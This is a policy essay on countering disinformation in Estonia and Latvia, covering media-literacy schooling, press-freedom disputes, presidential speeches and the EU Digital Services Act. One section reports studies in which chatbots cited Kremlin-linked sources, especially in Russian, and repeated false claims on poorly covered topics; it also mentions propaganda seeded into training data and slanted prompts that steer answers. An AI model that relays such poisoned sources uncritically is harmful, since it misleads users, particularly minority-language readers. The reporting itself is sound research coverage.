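Estonia began teaching media literacy early. Klesment reports that a 35-hour course called "Media and Influence", which covers techniques of manipulation, became compulsory in upper-secondary schools in 2011. Russian-language schools had to teach it only from September 2023. For twelve years, then, the state did not require the course for the pupils whom Russian state media could reach most easily. Media literacy has since entered the curricula of basic and vocational schools and, in 2025, of preschools.

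The ministry's report does not show how well any of this works. It describes an evaluation system that tracks teacher training, the subject's place in the curriculum, and the competence of teachers and pupils, using sources that include school feedback and students' theses. It reports no trial comparing pupils who took the 35-hour course with similar pupils who did not. Estonia may have missed a good opportunity for such a comparison in 2023, when it could have introduced the course in some Russian-language schools a year before the others.

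According to the report, the state usually funds media literacy for one budget year at a time, through several ministries, and foreign embassies have become important sponsors. The German embassy supported a University of Tartu project that has held workshops for more than 14,200 children and teenagers in rural areas. Adults are harder to reach, though they vote in elections and most left school long before AI Leap. Libraries and museums offer courses, but people of working age often lack the time or do not see the need, and minority-language communities remain difficult to involve.

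Juhansoo (2025) argues in *Mis toimub valimiste eel väär- ja desinformatsiooniga Baltikumis?* that broad media literacy is possible only if platforms do not work against it. Her examples include TikTok's plans to replace human moderators in Germany and Britain with automated systems, which would leave users, including children, to judge more of the content themselves.

### When a chatbot chooses the sources

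Karis's remark that the internet does not write by itself is a good rule for reading newspapers and following broadcasters, because a person is behind the text and the reader can ask what that person wants. A chatbot's answer has no such author. A model composes it, often from pages that a company's search system has selected and the user may never see.

Estonian schools have for years taught pupils to check a claim in several places. Õpetajate Leht's *Allikakriitika on tehisarule jalgu jäänud* (2026) points out that this works only if the places are independent. If a pupil consults ChatGPT, Google's AI summary, a health website and a TikTok video, all four may repeat the same original text, leaving the pupil with false confidence despite having followed the rule.

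*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for StratCom COE, examined which sources chatbots select. The researchers asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI summaries about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), they used 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks before and after the vote, and collected 18,263 answers. The table shows how many of these answers cited at least one source linked to a hostile state.

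| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The first column depends on the researchers' judgement about influence. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they assessed as following Kremlin narratives. But the gap between Russian and Latvian remains under the stricter definition and is proportionally larger.

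If the answers were independent of each other, a pupil who asked three such questions in Russian would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one that cites a hostile source. In Latvian, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The pupil would usually get no warning, since only 5.4 per cent of answers citing the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

The share of Russian-language answers citing hostile sources also varied by application, from 57.5 per cent for Gemini and 41.4 per cent for Claude to 20 per cent for Google's AI summaries and 16.8 per cent for OpenAI's search. A teacher could not safely use these figures to recommend a brand, because such advice could quickly mislead. In a much smaller Baltic test the year before, with four questions and five chatbots, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) had found Gemini the cleanest. The two tests used different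 questions, so they do not show that Gemini got worse.

An answer that cites a hostile source can still be accurate. Propastop notes that answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, used material from Russia's election commission to describe Latvia's voting system. The study does not show that the answers changed anyone's vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in hostile citations before the election. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of hostile citations. Openly Russian media and institutions accounted for far more, so these citations seem to result mainly from how the applications search.

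Chatbots may do worse on obscure topics. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI looked for weak spots, so the figure does not show how often chatbots mislead people in general.

The way a pupil phrases a question can also affect the answer. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and such citations were more likely when the question was slanted in Russia's favour. An Estonian study covered in BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) found that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many AI systems. A pupil who believes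 a Kremlin claim and words a question to match may therefore be more likely to get an answer that confirms it.

These findings are about Latvia, and the figures for Estonia could be higher or lower because Estonia has different Russian-language outlets and the researchers did not test AI Leap's application. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election suggests that the problem extends beyond Latvia and affects Russian rather than minority languages in general. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9 per cent of Russian-language answers there, against 0.1 per cent in Swedish and less than 1 per cent in Arabic and Somali.

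A sixteen-year-old in Narva who speaks Russian at home might ask a chatbot whether Estonia discriminates against Russian speakers. When the researchers asked the equivalent question about Latvia, hostile sources appeared in up to 80 per cent of the answers. The pupil might read a calm, fluent reply and see no obvious sign of propaganda. Asking a second chatbot in Russian may bring up the same material.

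Critical reading still helps this pupil, but it has to include opening the links, finding out who owns the sites, and asking again in Estonian. A 35-hour course could teach all three. However, few people will do this for every question, and a company can change the answers for everyone at once without users having to learn anything. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, two Russian state outlets, possibly because Anthropic had changed its search or filtering system.

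## Platforms, press freedom and the limits of state control

If a company can change overnight what its chatbot cites, a government may be tempted to tell it what to change. Karis had firm views on how far the state may go in controlling journalism, but said much less about what the state should demand of technology companies.

### The plan to supervise the news

Karis made his clearest statement on state control of the media on 20 August 2023, the anniversary of Estonia's restored independence. "State supervision of journalistic content is a bad idea," he said, in the text The Baltic Times published. He pointed out that the constitution names liberty before justice and the rule of law, and said that history shows the dangers of curbing freedom to avoid a threat. Opinion pieces about whether and how to control the media had left him "nonplussed".

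He did not identify those pieces, but he was probably reacting to a dispute earlier that summer. Estonia's Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA), which supervises broadcasters, wanted a law requiring media services to present valid and impartial positions in their news programmes. In ERR's *TTJA looking to regulate impartiality and validity of news programs*, Helen Rohtla, head of the agency's information society department, said that Britain and Latvia had similar rules. TTJA had not decided how it would check compliance, what the penalties would be, or whether to include programmes other than news. It also wanted to vet foreign channels before they reached Estonian viewers, and to be able to ask the Internal Security Service for its opinion.

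Rohtla had some good reasons. Estonia could act against a foreign channel only after it was on the air, while Latvia checked the owners first. She also thought some businesses were using the label of media freedom for political or personal gain. But her interviewer pointed out that a broadcaster could avoid the duty by calling its news programme something else, and she had no ready answer.

The press was hostile to the plan. Via Baltica's *Estonia: Editorials criticise proposed state control of free press* reports that two daily newspapers, Eesti Päevaleht and Postimees, rejected it in editorials on 5 July. The interior minister also opposed it. Urmet Kook, in *Enough of this nonsense, TTJA!*, argued that light state regulation and strong self-regulation had been Estonian journalism's greatest strength. People with a complaint could go to the Press Council, the industry's own complaints body,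 or sue. He thought state regulation would lead journalists to censor themselves.

Kook ran the public broadcaster's web portals and had served two terms on the Press Council, so he was hardly neutral. But he identified a real difficulty with the plan, which was that a state agency would have had to enforce balance by deciding which views deserved airtime and how much.

TTJA's director general, Kristi Talving, apologised for the confusion and said the rules would cover only programmes from outside the EU, according to Via Baltica. Kook replied that Rohtla had plainly meant Estonian media as well. By April 2025 the culture ministry had a much narrower bill. CEETV's *Estonia changes media legislation to restrict Russian propaganda* (2025) reports that it would let TTJA ban the transmission of hostile channels from outside the EU and would not impose a duty of balance. Karis's view had largely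 prevailed, but he probably deserves little of the credit because editors and ministers had objected weeks before he spoke.

Karis also stopped short of rejecting all restrictions. Via Baltica reports that TTJA had blocked 51 television channels and 273 websites by July 2023, and Karis did not mention these blocks in the speech. The Estonian Human Rights Centre accepted the limits on Russian state media, arguing that Russia's own censorship keeps these channels from taking part in democratic debate. Officials can apply that reasoning by finding out who controls a channel, without judging whether each news bulletin is fair.

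### What is gained, and is the gain assured?

Karis offered a more general test in his 2025 Independence Day address, when discussing constitutional amendments and voting rules rather than the media. He said that with every restriction of rights, Estonians must ask what specifically they want to gain and "demand assurance that anything will be gained at all". He argued that restrictions without convincing arguments would damage Estonia's standing as a state under the rule of law and so make it less secure.

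The test is still useful for the media. TTJA's original plan does badly on it, because "balance" is a vague gain and a broadcaster could avoid the rule by renaming a programme. Blocking a Russian state-owned channel does better, because it has the specific gain that fewer people will see the channel. That gain is not fully assured, since the same material can reach them through Telegram.

In July 2026 Karis had to decide on a law that changed the composition of the council governing the public broadcaster, ERR. According to *Parliament amends the Public Broadcasting Act to require an expert majority* (Bondarev, 2026), the council had consisted of one representative of each parliamentary group and four experts. Under the new rules, experts must outnumber the group representatives by one. With six groups in parliament, the groups' share falls from six of ten seats to six of thirteen.

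The opposition party Isamaa asked Karis to refuse to sign the law because of how parliament had passed it. He signed it, saying it did not contradict the constitution, but warned that it could harm press freedom if parties appointed people who defended party interests. Parliament still chooses the experts who form the new majority, so their independence depends on whom it picks.

Karis also defended press freedom abroad. In February 2024, according to The Baltic Times, he told the human rights conference that Estonia was co-leading the Media Freedom Coalition, a group of governments that speaks up for journalists. Estonia was also about to chair what the newspaper called the Internet Freedom Coalition, evidently the Freedom Online Coalition, whose member governments promote human rights on the internet. These groups work mainly through diplomacy and do not regulate platforms.

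In the same speech Karis said that to save themselves from disinformation, societies should raise people's awareness and keep explaining "what is real and what is not". This is compatible with what he said in 2023, because a ministry can publish a correction without having any power over a newspaper that ignores it.

### What he asked of technology companies

Karis asked companies for help more often than he asked them to accept obligations. In March 2025 he invited the Estonian technology sector to join in AI education, "whether as a financial supporter" or in other ways (The Baltic Times, *Estonian president to tech sector*, 2025). That August, in a speech at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech), he said that technology needs the critical insight of philosophers and lawyers to serve humanity. He included the responsible use of AI among the questions he left his audience to work on.

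On 10 October 2025, Karis hosted ten other EU heads of state in Tallinn for a meeting of the Arraiolos Group, an informal forum for presidents who do not sit in the European Council. AI was one of the meeting's two topics. The Baltic Times reported that he said Europe should help to shape AI and should not see its role as "championing restrictions and regulations". He argued that no country or company could be entirely sovereign in digital matters, so countries should aim for "conscious interdependence", which means knowing whom they depend on and acting accordingly.

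This is a sensible aim for a country that, as he had told Euronews, is too small to build its own AI systems. A school system that relies on one American chatbot could, for example, make sure it can switch to another. The reported remarks include no such example, and it is hard to tell what acting on this aim would mean for a social network.

In the Euronews interview that July, he had also told Davies that "rules and regulations and all these acts" would help to keep AI under control. This is compatible with his not wanting Europe to be known mainly for its rules. Later in October he took a similar message to the United States. The University of Chicago's *In UChicago visit, Estonian president links innovation and democracy* describes a talk on how innovation and "leading by example" drive Estonia's resilience and reform.

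Karis warned in 2024 that foreign manipulators were using internet platforms, but he does not seem to have proposed any specific duty for the companies that run them. He also does not seem to have said publicly whether platforms should be liable for what users post, whether they should label AI-generated content, how their algorithms should rank posts, or how old a child should be to join.

The Estonian government was more specific, at least about children. Estonia and Belgium were the only EU members that declined to sign the Jutland Declaration, which supports age limits, according to The Next Web's *Estonia is the rare EU country opposing bans on children’s social media*. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, wanted the EU to make platforms obey existing law instead. According to Via Baltica, she objected that age checks are easy to bypass and would require everyone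 to confirm their identity online.

Karis's test would lead to similar doubts, because a ban that children can easily get around may not do any good. France's Constitutional Council reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it struck down a social media ban for under-15s as "neither necessary, nor appropriate, nor proportionate", according to Il Foglio's *Banning social media for minors is pointless. Just look at Estonia* (2026). But Estonia's policy was the government's, and there is no evidence that Karis had a part in it.

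### Kallas and Rinkēvičs

Kaja Kallas wanted Europe to go after the people behind manipulation. "Winning a fight requires a shield and a sword," she said in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Kaja Kallas calls for development of EU’s offensive weapons*. In her keynote the following month, she described a market in which contractors sell bot farms and influencer networks to states that want to interfere abroad. She proposed making this business unprofitable through sanctions and through tax and cyber investigations into cryptocurrency payments.

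Her approach addresses hidden coordination, which critical reading cannot. In the Romanian campaign, she said, paid TikTok influencers promoted Russia's preferred candidate alongside the bots. A careful reader can check one post but has almost no way of seeing that the same client is behind a thousand others. Investigators who can trace payments and compare accounts have a much better chance.

Kallas's main example of success was Moldova. Before its 2025 election, the authorities introduced prison sentences for buying votes and worked with intelligence services to expose interference. She concluded that Russia's effort failed. But Moldova and the EU also ran a large publicity campaign, and the EU paid for parks, playgrounds and running water in villages, so it is hard to say how much the exposure contributed. She conceded that the perpetrators can adapt as fast as the EU imposes sanctions.

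Some of what Kallas proposed also comes close to judging content. The EU's sanctions list includes people and businesses that spread propaganda and conspiracy theories about the war in Ukraine. She said that Europe also has tools to act against content that is "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory or fraudulent". To act against content that is merely misleading, a state has to decide what misleads people, and Karis objected to states making that kind of decision about journalism.

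American officials accused Europe of restricting free speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Kaja Kallas replied that her country, Estonia, ranked second on the press freedom index and the United States 58th, according to The Baltic Times' *Kaja Kallas's jabs at the US draw widespread response* (2026). Estonia's high ranking is evidence that its journalists work freely, but not that any particular platform rule is good. Yurukova argues in *Why Freedom of Speech in the EU Is Not Equivalent* that such criticism has more to do with resistance to platform regulation than with speech, though the critics' objection could be correct even if she is right about their motives.

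Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, was more worried about AI itself. In a speech at a forum in Riga on 21 November 2025 (*Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča uzruna Valsts konkurētspējas komisijas Mākslīgā intelekta forumā*), he said that disinformation and deepfakes were already flooding the information space. He also said that putting propaganda into AI training data was becoming a tool of "global malign influence", and that AI had to be accountable as well as ethical and transparent.

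This is a good reason to put duties on AI companies. Pupils in Tallinn or Riga cannot inspect a model's training data, however well they are taught, but the developer can filter it. The StratCom study of chatbots examined the sources they cite in their answers, not their training data, so it does not settle how serious the problem is.

Rinkēvičs also said that hybrid threats, including election interference, require "AI-enabled solutions". Software that detects deepfakes would be an obvious example, though he did not specifically call for it. A detector estimates whether a video is synthetic without needing to assess the speaker's politics. But it will make mistakes, and a false alarm could discredit a genuine recording of a politician shortly before a vote.

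The two presidents differed only slightly. Rinkēvičs wanted Latvia to argue for EU rules that are "predictable, innovation-friendly, and safe", which Karis could probably have endorsed. But Rinkēvičs named a danger that only developers can deal with and said AI must be accountable for it, while Karis rarely followed his warnings with such a demand.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes large platforms responsible for some of these dangers. It applies to online platforms of every size, but its strictest rules are for platforms and search engines that about 10 per cent or more of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission supervises these larger services itself. The law professor Steve Peers explains the rules in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

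A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" created by its design, its algorithms or its users' behaviour. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, public health, elections and civic discourse. The platform must then reduce them and pay for an independent audit. It must also offer users a feed that is not based on profiling, publish a searchable record of its advertising, give researchers access to data, and explain its algorithms to regulators.

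The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept a binding promise to change. It can hardly ever get a platform banned, because a ban requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. OpenAI therefore has to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to elections and civic discourse in the EU. The Commission could reasonably ask whether this assessment covers the hostile state media that chatbots cite when answering in Russian, though it would have to decide how serious the problem is.

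The Commission has begun to use its powers, mostly on matters other than political manipulation. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). In July 2026 it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA penalty until then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, as Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine*. Meta promised users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible way to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), published on 30 November.

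On 6 November, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over how it recommends videos. Martin (2026) explains in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends. The Commission was concerned about videos on sadness, self-harm and body image. EU officials said they had never before directly challenged a major platform's practice of recommending whatever keeps users engaged. A feed of this kind could just as easily draw someone into political falsehoods, but the finding does not cover them.

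On 3 December the Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's first four annual risk assessments all identified the danger, but it remained largely unchanged. The Commission said Meta had done too little to detect fake accounts set up to post such advertisements in bulk, and should verify its advertisers' identities. Both TikTok and Meta can still contest the findings.

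The law lets very large platforms address systemic risks as they see fit because there are no settled benchmarks for each risk, according to Pärnalaas, an expert quoted in Eesti Elu. A platform could report that it has reduced the risk to elections, and the Commission would have no agreed measure for disputing the claim.

### Conduct and content

Platforms can be held responsible for much manipulation without the state judging what people say, as long as the rules concern conduct. Suppose that before a municipal election, a foreign contractor runs 2,000 fake Estonian accounts that all share a video. In it, an actress posing as a mother from Narva complains that the switch to Estonian-language teaching has ruined her son's marks. The contractor also buys advertisements for the video without naming its client. In the same week, a real mother in Narva posts the same complaint about her own son.

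| What somebody checks | The contractor's video | The real mother's post |
|---|---|---|
| Are the account holders who they claim to be? | No: the platform removes the accounts | Yes: the post stays up |
| Who paid to promote it? | A hidden client: the platform must find out or refuse the advertisement | Nobody |
| Is the complaint about the reform fair? | Somebody has to judge the reform | Somebody has to judge the reform |

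Checks on accounts and payments distinguish a real mother's post criticising the school reform from a fake one with the same wording. These checks can be done without an opinion on the reform, whereas enforcing a rule against unfair criticism would require one and could remove both posts.

A deepfake is a little harder to deal with. If the contractor makes a video in which the education minister seems to announce the closure of every Russian-language kindergarten, the platform has to find out whether the minister said this. That is a question of fact, which the ministry can usually answer quickly, and people remain free to argue about kindergartens. But the platform would also have to recognise satire, which requires it to consider what the video means.

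Rules on conduct can also do harm. If platforms demanded identity documents from everyone, they would expose people with good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as a Kremlin critic with relatives in Russia. Platforms can avoid much of this harm by looking for signs of coordination, such as hundreds of accounts posting the same video within a minute from the same few devices.

Rules on conduct also fail to cover many false claims. Estonians who repeat a false Kremlin claim under their own names, without being paid, break no such rule. The state can answer the claim and schools can prepare people to doubt it, but a rule that silenced these speakers would regulate content.

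The DSA does not fully separate regulating how platforms work from supervising what they carry. To say that a service harms "civic discourse", a regulator needs some idea of what healthy discourse is. Whether it ends up supervising content then depends largely on the remedy. If the Commission makes TikTok rely less on what users last watched when recommending videos, the change affects every subject equally. If it asked a platform to show fewer posts that officials consider disinformation, it would be supervising content through a private company.

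Karis's 2023 principle allows rules on fake accounts and hidden advertisers, because neither involves supervising journalism. He did not draw this distinction himself, so it does not show that he supports the DSA. His 2025 test is harder for the law to pass. The DSA is meant to reduce the number of hidden campaigns that reach voters, but to confirm that it does, outside researchers would have to measure how far such campaigns spread before and after a platform changes its practices. The DSA entitles researchers to data for this purpose, but EU DisinfoLab reports that slow regulators and resistance from platforms have stalled requests by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems.
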